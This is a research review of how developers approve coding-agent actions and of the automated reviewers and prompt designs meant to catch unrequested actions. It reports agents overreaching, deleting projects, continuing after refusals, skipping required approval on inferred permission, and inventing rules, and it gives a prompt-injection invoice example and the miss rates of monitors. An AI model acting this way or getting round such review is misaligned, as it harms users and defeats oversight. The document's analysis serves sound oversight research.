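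Unrequested actions account for a minority of developers' objections to coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. They labeled 10.2% of the episodes as overreach. Typically, the agent took a question as permission to change the code, or took a narrow task as a reason to add infrastructure nobody had requested.

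The 10.2% excludes some unrequested actions that Tang and colleagues counted as violations of a limit the developer had stated (38.3%). These violations include running destructive commands on cloud systems without authorization. The researchers found only 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse. In most of them, an agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation or by deleting work that the developer hadn't yet saved to the project's history.

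These logs are good evidence of what developers notice and dislike, but they can't show what developers miss, because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if someone objected to it. Overreach made up a shrinking share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. This could be because agents were overreaching less compared with their other failings, or because developers had stopped noticing or minding it, and the logs can't distinguish between these explanations.

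### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared outcomes under manual approval with those under its automated reviewer. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

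Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures come closer than any other usage data to counting harmful unrequested actions that got through, but they are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each type of session. If the safety system flagged ten of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 automated ones, perhaps because a blocked attempt also raises a flag, serious harm would occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 automated ones. Serious harm is more common in automated sessions if they are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. If they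 are flagged less often than manual ones, the true advantage of automated review is larger than it appears.

Users also chose which kind of review to have. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If users were already doing that in May and June, more of the manual sessions would have involved live databases, with more chances to damage one. Users' experience with agents, the length of sessions and the models in use could also have differed.

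People may not have seen and approved every harmful action in a manually approved session. Half of command-line users had standing rules, which may have let some of these actions run. Anthropic doesn't separate those actions from the ones people approved themselves. The 6.3% therefore reflects manual approval as people had set it up, which is useful for choosing a default but gives little evidence of how well they read prompts.

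The grades are also uncertain because a model had to judge whether users had "explicitly" asked for something, which is hard when requests are short, and Anthropic's article reports no check of these grades against human judgments. If the model graded more leniently whenever the session showed that an automated reviewer had allowed an action, that could create a gap between the groups. Random mistakes affecting both groups equally wouldn't explain the gap, because they would tend to make the groups look more alike. Anthropic gives no session counts or margins of error. The comparison agrees with the tester experiment on which approach is safer, but it is weak evidence of how much safer automated review is.

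### Habituation or earned trust among code reviewers

When approvals rise over time, reviewers may have stopped looking, or they may have learned that the agent does good work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Habituation at the Gate*, using reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents during 2025, 11,429 reviews in total. Reviewers could approve, request changes, or comment without giving a verdict. Comments without a verdict were the most common.

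The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. The table compares the earliest and latest tenths of each reviewer's reviews.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
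| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. Pull requests didn't get smaller, so size probably didn't make the later ones easier to review. They also fitted a model for each reviewer that predicted approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had done. Approval was associated with experience but not with the date. But a person's review count can only rise over time, so the two effects are hard to separate, especially when half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer.

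Approvals of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. So reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But this doesn't favor habituation over earned trust, because approvals would also rise only for agents if their code was improving. All four of the main agents in the study received updates that year.

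The main evidence for habituation is that reviewers whose approval rates rose tended to comment less (a correlation of −0.56). Yu and colleagues argue that someone who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more but inspect the code just as closely. But the number of comments depends on how many problems a reviewer finds as well as how hard they look, so someone who reads good code carefully also has little to write.

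Waiting times don't show whether reviewers were habituated or their trust was earned. The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues. Nobody knows how much of that time reviewers spent reading. Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation but acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality and can't rule out earned trust. Planting equally serious defects in early and late pull requests would be a much better test.

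Even a perfect version of this study would miss unrequested actions that don't show up in the changed code. A reviewer can spot an extra feature there, but not that the agent read a password file or deleted a folder elsewhere while writing it.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that people who check code carefully don't necessarily check an agent's actions carefully. In the survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

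Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without close review.

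Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more. Learning about an incident is unlikely to make someone careless, but people who follow news about agents may be keener on them or more honest about their own habits.

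Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without checking them closely. They didn't make up for it with other safeguards.

These answers describe general habits, and skipping a close review can be sensible when little is at stake. The researchers discarded 380 of the survey's 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast. The remaining 203 respondents aren't a representative sample of developers.

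### How practitioners decide and when they stop watching

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. Many looked at only part of the request, such as the name of the file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

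About three-quarters of participants said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Two-thirds said they were less likely to allow an action that didn't fit the task. If they do as they say, they are more likely to catch an unrequested action when it looks out of place. But someone who skims requests may not notice that one is unexpected, and so may not read it more carefully.

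Repetition made people less careful, as a third of respondents admitted. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." This interviewee also thought it was impossible to read them all. About 32% watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable, and 40.2% sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring. Deadlines had a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described having the agent generate it, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading anything.

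The same person may click Allow on one day because they have come to trust the agent, and on another because they are tired or in a hurry. The researchers therefore warn against software that uses past approvals to decide what to allow in future. If it treats every click as a preference, it could turn a tired user's habits into permanent rules.

Self-reports probably overstate how careful people are. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, and 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. Interviews can explain why people stop checking, but they can't measure how many unrequested actions people miss, because people can't report what they didn't notice.

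### Permitted but not asked for

Several interviewees had caught agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the user wanted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change a single project, and it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permissions sometimes created extra files and edited the project's README, its introductory document. Both users had allowed access to a place or a type of action, but they hadn't asked for everything the agent could do with that access.

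*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do. Participants' requests partly matched this conclusion, with 56.1% wanting finer control over permissions and resources and 57.9% wanting a lasting record of what the agent had done. Finer control would have kept the first agent out of the other projects, but it would have helped less with the README, which belonged to the project the agent was supposed to work on.

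A refusal can be ambiguous in the same way. One interviewee refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, after which it stopped asking but carried on with the job. The interviewee felt it had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting their limits. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file might mean only that the agent shouldn't read that file, or that it shouldn't do anything requiring the password. An ordinary Deny button doesn't distinguish the two. In usage logs, both would count as a successful refusal, even if the agent went on to do what the user had meant to forbid.

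Anthropic's internal incident log contains cases where the user's request was ambiguous. In one example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project's history. The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic presents these as actions its automated reviewer is designed to block. The examples show that an unrequested action can look almost identical to the requested one, but they don't show how often such actions happen or how often a person would have caught them.

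### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. They left out cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, so the collection is mostly about things people didn't ask for. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing that it had caused damage.

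In 76 reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files it should have archived. In 50, it understood the task but went further than it should have. One agent was asked to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all of the project's code. Zhong and colleagues also identified other causes, and a report can have more than one.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do (six reports involved both problems). A prompt for "python3 setup.py", for example, looks like a routine installation step, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file. Another prompt showed a long string of shell commands and included an option to skip future prompts for one of them, "sed -i", which can rewrite files.

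Most of Zhong and colleagues' 105 cases involved no review at the time, and in most of the others the reviewer had too little information. The total is therefore not a count of how often someone looked at a bad request and missed it. The study has no category for a person who saw a clear prompt and approved it anyway. Some careless approvals may be missing from the count because people who report a bug have little reason to mention that they clicked Allow without reading.

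Public reports leave out the cases where someone caught a bad plan, because a person who refuses a harmful deletion has no damage to report. These reports therefore can't be used to calculate a catch rate. They are more useful for showing how approval fails and whether people notice the damage afterward. Among reports of incidents and attacks that included this information, users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of cases, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. The unnoticed cases came from security researchers and mostly involved silent theft of credentials. Their real share is surely higher, since victims can't report what they haven't noticed.

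Noticing quickly often wasn't enough to prevent lasting damage. Among reports where it was clear whether users could recover, 40% involved losses that were at least partly permanent. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

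## Tests of prompts designed to make unrequested actions visible

In some of Zhong and colleagues' incident reports, the approval prompt showed people a command but not what it would do to their files, so they never had a fair chance to refuse. A better prompt could show the exact details of the action, repeat the user's original request, or state that the user never asked for this step. Researchers have proposed all of these but tested few of them on people.

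### What current prompts show

In their April 2026 survey of production agents, Wang and colleagues recorded what users see when an agent asks for approval. By default, ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus asked whether to allow an action without giving any context. Claude Code displayed the raw command, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people can't. A few screens were more informative. Gemini CLI explained the risk when an agent requested wider permissions, Claude Code showed file edits line by line, and the coding agent Devin presented its plan before starting work.

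Approval screens give the most information for file edits and whole plans, but most prompts in daily use are for single commands and show only one line of text.

None of the 21 systems let users see or set labels for how far to trust an action's data or tools, although eight academic papers had proposed ways to do it. Wang and colleagues doubt that the effort of labeling is the reason, because no company had adopted the low-effort designs either. They suggest that people readily judge whether an action is risky but don't naturally think about whether a data source is trustworthy. If they are right, the prompt "you didn't ask for this" should be easier to use than "this came from an untrusted source", because it describes an action and users already know what they asked for.

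### Four prompts for the same requests

An action can look fine by itself and still break a limit the user set earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

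The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompt designs. After two practice trials, each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke a restriction in the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had 12 steps.

The simplest prompt briefly described the action. The next added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. Another also displayed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The most elaborate design contained the same facts as the log but linked them together. It quoted the user's restriction, showed the pending action, and stated the combined consequence just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the reviewer read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice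 rows and would now send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind the statement but had to decide for themselves whether the action broke the restriction.

The table gives the results, with d′ calculated from the approval rates. Workload is the average score on a standard 0-to-100 questionnaire.

| Prompt | Bad requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | d′ | Median decision time | Workload |
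|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 1.3 | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 1.4 | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, instructions and log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 1.6 | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Same facts, linked | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 1.8 | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The catch rate rose from 45.0% with the simplest prompt to 75.8% with the most elaborate. This difference is unlikely to be chance, and it would still just reach statistical significance if each person's six answers to bad requests counted as one. The rise in d′ shows that people became better at telling bad requests from legitimate ones, but they also became more willing to refuse in general, and their false refusal rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2%.

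The effects of the individual steps are much less certain. Each one prevented only 10 to 14 bad approvals out of 120, too few to establish that any single addition works. This matters most for the last step, because linking the facts is the paper's main proposal. Adjusted for differences among participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction in bad approvals from linking was 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the experiment doesn't establish that linking the facts protects people better than listing them. Linking did seem to save about five seconds per decision, though the interval for that estimate only just excludes zero.

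When reviewers had to trace a file through several earlier steps to judge a bad request, they approved 7 of 30 with the log and 7 of 30 with the linked prompt. Linking should help most with these requests, but the researchers suggest that a single sentence may be too short to describe such a chain of steps.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment can't show how much people gain from seeing their own request again, because the design that added the user's instructions also added the log. The answer would be useful, since the request is easy to display and needs no judgment by software. The participants were also reviewing restrictions that somebody else had written. A person who wrote "summary totals only" ten minutes ago may not need the reminder, but after a few hours and several other tasks they might need it as much as the participants did.

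The exact details could directly reveal only a third of the bad requests, such as those that named a forbidden recipient. The other two-thirds were bad because of what the agent had done earlier. Exact details might help more in a job where most bad requests can be recognized from the action itself.

Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, a much larger share than in normal use. If only ten of 1,000 requests were bad and people refused at the same rates, they would catch between seven and eight of the ten with the linked prompt, compared with four or five with the short description. They would also refuse about 140 legitimate requests instead of about 83. At the median speeds, answering 200 prompts a day would take an hour and 51 minutes instead of 54 minutes. Few people would accept that for every file edit, so a prompt like this makes sense only for the few actions that could do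 serious harm.

Every bad request in the study also broke an explicit restriction. Users seldom write restrictions for things they don't expect, and the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an unrequested action that no restriction covers.

Finally, the participants always saw a correct statement of consequences, but real software would have to infer those consequences. The researchers tested their monitoring software separately on 120 violations. It flagged 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. It also raised false alarms on five of 120 legitimate actions. When the software misses something, a reviewer who relies on its statement might be worse off than one with a plain log. The researchers therefore call for a study in which some statements are deliberately wrong.

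When the software compared actions with the user's instructions, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers removed that comparison, it caught only 30, and its false alarms tripled. A general warning that an action is sensitive is therefore a poor substitute for checking the action against what the user allowed.

### Prompts generated from the action itself

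Exact details help only if they are accurate. If the agent writes the prompt, the user approves the agent's description, which may not match the action that runs. With a trusted display, separate software generates the prompt from the tool call that will run. In the untidy folder from Qu and colleagues' test, a trusted display would show .env.old even if the agent had written only "remove leftover files".

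Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested such a prompt on language models acting as approvers. They gave 15 models from nine vendors 23 bad requests and 11 legitimate ones that resembled them. Each model judged every request both from the agent's description and from a trusted display, whose text was generated from the action itself. The models refused 30% of the bad requests with the description and 98% with the trusted display. Refusal rates for individual models ranged from 13 to 52% with the description and from 90 to 100% with the display.

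The 30% is weak evidence of how carefully the models read, because many descriptions left out whatever was wrong. In one case, a bad request and a legitimate one had identical descriptions, so no reviewer could have told them apart.

The models refused none of the legitimate requests when shown the agent's description, but refused 16% when shown the trusted display. Most of these false refusals happened because the researchers, to avoid using real content, had put a placeholder where the text of a report or message would normally go. Only the trusted display showed the placeholder, and in 88 of the 103 false refusals, the model objected that the agent was about to send it. Without those cases, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%. The placeholders can't explain the high catch rate. Even if every refusal of a bad request that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss, the catch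 rate would still have been 92%.

The false refusals point to a difficulty with revealing more on the screen, since reviewers then have more to object to, and some of it will be irrelevant. Designers would have to show the contents of a message or file in a form that users recognize.

Kodathala and colleagues tested models, not people, and they state that their results are not evidence of how often people catch bad requests. The models always compared the display with the user's task, which people often don't do. In the experiment with 80 volunteers, exact details cut approvals of bad requests only from 55.0% to 43.3%, although most of those requests couldn't be recognized as bad from the action alone. An accurate display helps people catch a bad action only if they read it, and Anthropic's testers usually approved a dangerous command even though it was on the screen.

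It is also unclear whether the agent's own explanation should stay on the screen. Kodathala and colleagues kept it in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box changed at most two of any model's 34 decisions. People might rely on the explanation more than the models did, since plain English is easier to read than a list of technical details. In a separate simulation, an approver was programmed to believe the agent. It let through 54% of bad requests whether or not the trusted details were shown, and 5% when the explanation was removed. That result follows from the programming, but a busy person who reads only the explanation would behave in much the same way.

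### A five-step plan, listed and then sorted

A trusted display shows what an action is, but the user still has to work out whether it is part of the task. Software could help by separating the steps in a plan that the user asked for from those they didn't.

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells a coding agent, "Email customers a receipt when they pay." The shop's software already has an email service. The agent proposes this plan:

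1. Find where the shop confirms a payment.
2. Set up an account with a new email service.
3. Write the receipt.
4. Upload the customer list to the new service.
5. Send a receipt after each payment.

The shop doesn't need another email service, and a receipt requires only the address of the person who has just paid. If the owner approves the plan, an outside company will get every customer's details. The plan still looks sensible because setting up a service and uploading a list look like preparation for sending email.

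A sorted version would contain the same five steps:

| Heading | Step | Basis in the request |
|---|---|---|
| You asked for this | Find where the shop confirms a payment | "when they pay" |
| You asked for this | Write the receipt | "a receipt" |
| You asked for this | Send a receipt after each payment | "Email customers" |
| You did not ask for this | Set up an account with a new email service | None found |
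| You did not ask for this | Upload the customer list to the new service | None found |

The owner now has two steps to question instead of five, and those two no longer borrow credibility from the sensible steps around them.

Real plans contain steps like these. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies users' complaints about agents, paraphrases a post by someone who spent a long time reviewing plans because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, including a new email service when one already existed. The collection has 117 reports of unexpected plans and 763 of agents that departed from the expected course, such as a plan they had already shared with the user. These counts don't measure how often either problem occurs. But because agents can depart from a plan after sharing it, sorting the plan's steps for the user wouldn't be enough. The software would also have to compare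 each action with the approved steps when the agent tries to run it.

### What has to establish the label

Asking the agent which steps the user requested would be the easiest way to produce these headings, but it would again let the agent control what the user sees, and there are several reasons not to trust its account.

Agents can record permissions and rules that nobody gave them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined the summaries agents write when they hand over a task and found unsupported rules about which actions need approval. In 46 cases, the agent had connected approval with the action in its earlier reasoning, often as a guess. Those invented rules were cautious, but an invented permission would be harder to notice because the agent would carry on without asking for approval.

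An agent may also be unable to report what led it to a step. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that models took account of text identifying where information came from, but sources without authority still influenced their choices somewhat. An agent could therefore attribute a step to the user's request when an email or web page had contributed to it.

At least one product has let a model decide, without showing the user, whether an action was requested. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes went ahead without asking, for instance to create an email draft. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Creating the draft may have been reasonable, but the users had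 no chance to dispute that inference. Kodathala and colleagues were more cautious in designing their trusted display, which marks the agent's statement about where an action came from as unverified.

A more reliable label would come from separate software that receives the user's exact words and nothing an attacker could have written. One component of *PROVISO* (2026), a defense against prompt injection, works roughly this way. A helper model receives only the user's request and a list of the functions the agent can use, so an instruction planted in an email can't influence it. The helper returns the shortest sequence of functions that the request supports, leaving blank any values the agent will have to look up. An approval screen could label any step outside that sequence "you did not ask for this".

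In the shop example, the helper would probably flag the upload of the customer list. But it might accept the new email service, because emailing customers requires one and the helper hasn't seen the code that already contains one. Letting it read the shop's code would fix this mistake, but would also expose it to any instructions hidden there.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser that reads the recipient, amount or file directly from the form an agent is about to submit, and labels each one as coming from the user's instruction or from a web page. Web pages can't alter the display because it belongs to the browser, and the action runs only if the user confirms it. The evaluation used a simulated approver, so it doesn't show whether people would notice or understand the labels.

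Labels for details need careful wording because legitimate details often come from outside the request. A user who writes "pay the plumber's invoice" expects the agent to get the account number from the invoice, so a warning that the user didn't supply the number would appear on nearly every honest payment. The opposite mistake is to treat a detail as authorized because it appears in a document the agent was supposed to read. *AIRGuard* (2026) calls this kind of error authority confusion, and points out that a document can mention a valid email address without making it a permitted recipient. For the plumber's invoice, a more useful label might show the user which detail to check: "You asked for this payment. The account number came from an email you received today."

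### When the labels are wrong or unwelcome

Suppose software sorts 1,000 steps, of which 100 are unrequested, and gets 90% of each kind right. It would put 180 steps under "you did not ask for this", and half of them would be steps the user had asked for or that the job needed. It would mark the other 820 as requested, including ten that were unrequested. Users might soon ignore a warning that is wrong half the time. They might also stop checking the steps marked as requested and miss the ten unrequested ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' check marks and Li, Dai and colleagues' alerts seemed to reassure some people in the same way.

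Correctly labeling an action as unrequested has limits too, because an unrequested action can still be welcome. A label would probably not have changed the minds of Yan's participants about the call to the airport, and it should not have. It might have helped more with the old work timesheet.

Yan's experiment could be extended to test whether labels help people catch unrequested actions. When a model screened the actions first, people saw ten prompts, most of them for unrequested actions, but nothing on the screen indicated this. Another group could review the same ten prompts with labels added. Because three of the ten were for required actions, the test would also show whether the labels made people refuse actions they should approve.

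### Vague requests and missing ones

Labels are only as precise as the request. If the shop owner had written "improve the checkout", almost any step could count as part of the job, including adding a new email service. Software with a loose standard would put every step under "you asked for this", and software with a strict one would put almost every step under "you did not ask for this". The owner would learn very little from either result.

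People who try to set limits on an agent can word them too vaguely for software to enforce. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 16 people wrote a total of 48 restrictions in their own words, and the software turned 45 into enforceable rules. The three failures came from two participants, who used vague wording such as "don't touch my photos", which could mean that the agent shouldn't delete photos or that it shouldn't even open them.

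As one remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that software look for unclear points in the task description and ask the user about them before the agent starts, while the user is still thinking about the job. They cite a study of coding agents in which clarifying questions raised task success by up to 74% compared with agents that couldn't ask. The study didn't measure whether users caught unrequested steps. Still, the answers would give labels a firmer basis. If the shop owner says that "improve the checkout" means making it load faster, a step that uploads the customer list no longer fits the request.

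Some steps will remain unclear, and putting them under a third heading, such as "your request doesn't settle this", would be more accurate than forcing them under one of the other two. The monitor behind the linked prompt similarly reported missing evidence separately from violations. But if most steps ended up under the third heading, users would have to review the plan almost as if it had no labels. A more modest alternative is to quote the original request beside each action, which avoids wrong labels but leaves users to compare the two themselves.

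When agents such as Dots and Muse propose work unasked, the warning "you did not ask for this" would apply to every proposal, so it wouldn't help users tell good proposals from bad ones. Showing what triggered the proposal would be more helpful, for example an email from an address the user has never written to.

### Delays and typed confirmation

Nobody appears to have published a user test of labels like these on agents' approval prompts, or of forced delays or typed confirmation, where the user has to enter something such as a file name before the agent can act. The lack of evidence is surprising because all three are easy to build.

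Researchers have tried many similar techniques elsewhere. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reviewed 24 papers and counted 73 designs that deliberately make an interface less smooth, for instance by having people wait, explain their reasoning or check something before they continue. The designs came from fields such as social media, writing tools and programming education.

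The most relevant results concern people's reliance on AI advice. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who had to wait for an AI's suggestion thought more analytically and relied on the AI less. According to *Who Thinks First?* (2026), making people reason about a problem before they see an AI's recommendation can reduce their reliance on bad advice, but often makes the system less pleasant to use.

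In those experiments, people had time to form their own view before they saw the AI's. A delay on an approval prompt doesn't allow this, because the proposal is already on the screen. Plan approval could recreate it by asking users what they expect the job to involve before showing them the plan. A shop owner who had just written "find the payment step, write a receipt, send it" would be more likely to wonder about the customer list. This would be too much work for routine jobs, and its effect on approvals is untested.

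Research on security warnings gives some reason to try approval prompts that make users wait or type something before approving an action. However, a user who types ".env.old" to confirm a deletion has read the name but may not want the file deleted.

Typing a file name to confirm an action takes several seconds, and that delay alone might change what people decide. A test of typed confirmation therefore needs to compare typing with a wait of the same length. *Who Thinks First?* makes this kind of comparison for AI assistance, between help that unlocks once people engage with the problem and help that unlocks after an equally long wait.

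## Asking less often and letting software review first

Prompts that take half a minute to answer are practical for only a few actions a day, so something else has to handle the rest. In Turan's model, a reviewer who gets tired catches more bad actions when software screens requests first, as long as it passes the right ones to the reviewer.

Frequent prompts also lead people to remove their own protection. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex who, like many Claude Code users, avoid prompts by giving the agent full access to the computer or writing very broad rules. One user had a standing rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

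Anthropic's Claude Code team applies similar reasoning to finished code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes aiming for the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or reversed changes. That target makes sense, but it counts only failures that somebody notices, and a password copied into a script causes no incident until someone misuses it.

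### Sandboxes and narrower permissions

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever it tries to do. By default, Codex can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it can't use the network. Actions within those limits don't need an approval prompt. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have needed approval.

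A sandbox limits damage without anyone judging the action, but it doesn't account for what the user requested. The files the agent had to tidy in Qu and colleagues' folder included .env.old, so a sandbox like this one would let the agent delete that file. An undo function would help more. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval methods in a setup that rolls back any command the reviewer blocks. One of the systems it compares, YoloFS, has no reviewer and summarizes the changes after every command.

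Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation recommends adjusting the sandbox first, for example by adding a scratch folder or allowing one exact test command.

Another approach is to grant only the permissions that a task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two models that choose these permissions automatically. One model removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and the other did so in 11%. Each mistake either stops the work or sends the user another request.

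### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's automated reviewer is part of a setting called auto mode. A tool call goes through up to three steps:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A rule can forbid a command, require a prompt or allow the command. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program.
2. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later through version control.
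3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file changes elsewhere on the computer.

The reviewer is a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, to guard against prompt injection. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. When it showed the reviewer only the tool calls, the reviewer missed less overreach but blocked things users had plainly requested.

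If the agent cancels "job abc123", a reviewer that can't see results can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer a few selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work.

Review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean toward blocking. Any action it passes runs. If it flags an action, it gets the same material again in the second stage and reasons before deciding whether to release the action. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreach. The two stages together blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of overreach. About three-fifths of the misses with both stages were actions that the first stage had flagged and the second released.

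The reviewer has more than 20 rules about what to block, including destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on code or credentials the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The rules allow narrow exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists. The reviewer must also consider what the user authorized. It is instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than permission to act, and to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and auto mode blocked the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

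### What happens after a block

The agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. It can also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or stops if it is running without a screen. For some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organization, the user's permission isn't enough, so the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

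Most blocks may be false, but a false refusal usually requires only one retry. If one action in 1,000 is bad, the March error rates would lead to about eight correct blocks and 40 false ones per 10,000 actions. If sessions averaged 26 actions, false refusals alone would lead to a block in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic reports about the same share at the company Gusto, but takes it as evidence that auto mode is useful.

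Limits on repeated attempts keep an agent from retrying until the reviewer approves, much as a cap on login requests would hinder push bombing. But when Claude Code reaches its limit, a person takes over from software that has just blocked several actions. The next request is probably much more likely than usual to be bad, so the prompt should at least show what the software blocked and why. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how well people judge requests at that point.

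### Error rates from different tests

Anthropic has published these figures for auto mode:

| Published | Test set | Missed | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Not measured | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | Not measured |
| March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | Not measured |
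| August 2026 | Synthetic attacks, before improvements | 12% | Not reported |
| August 2026 | Synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |

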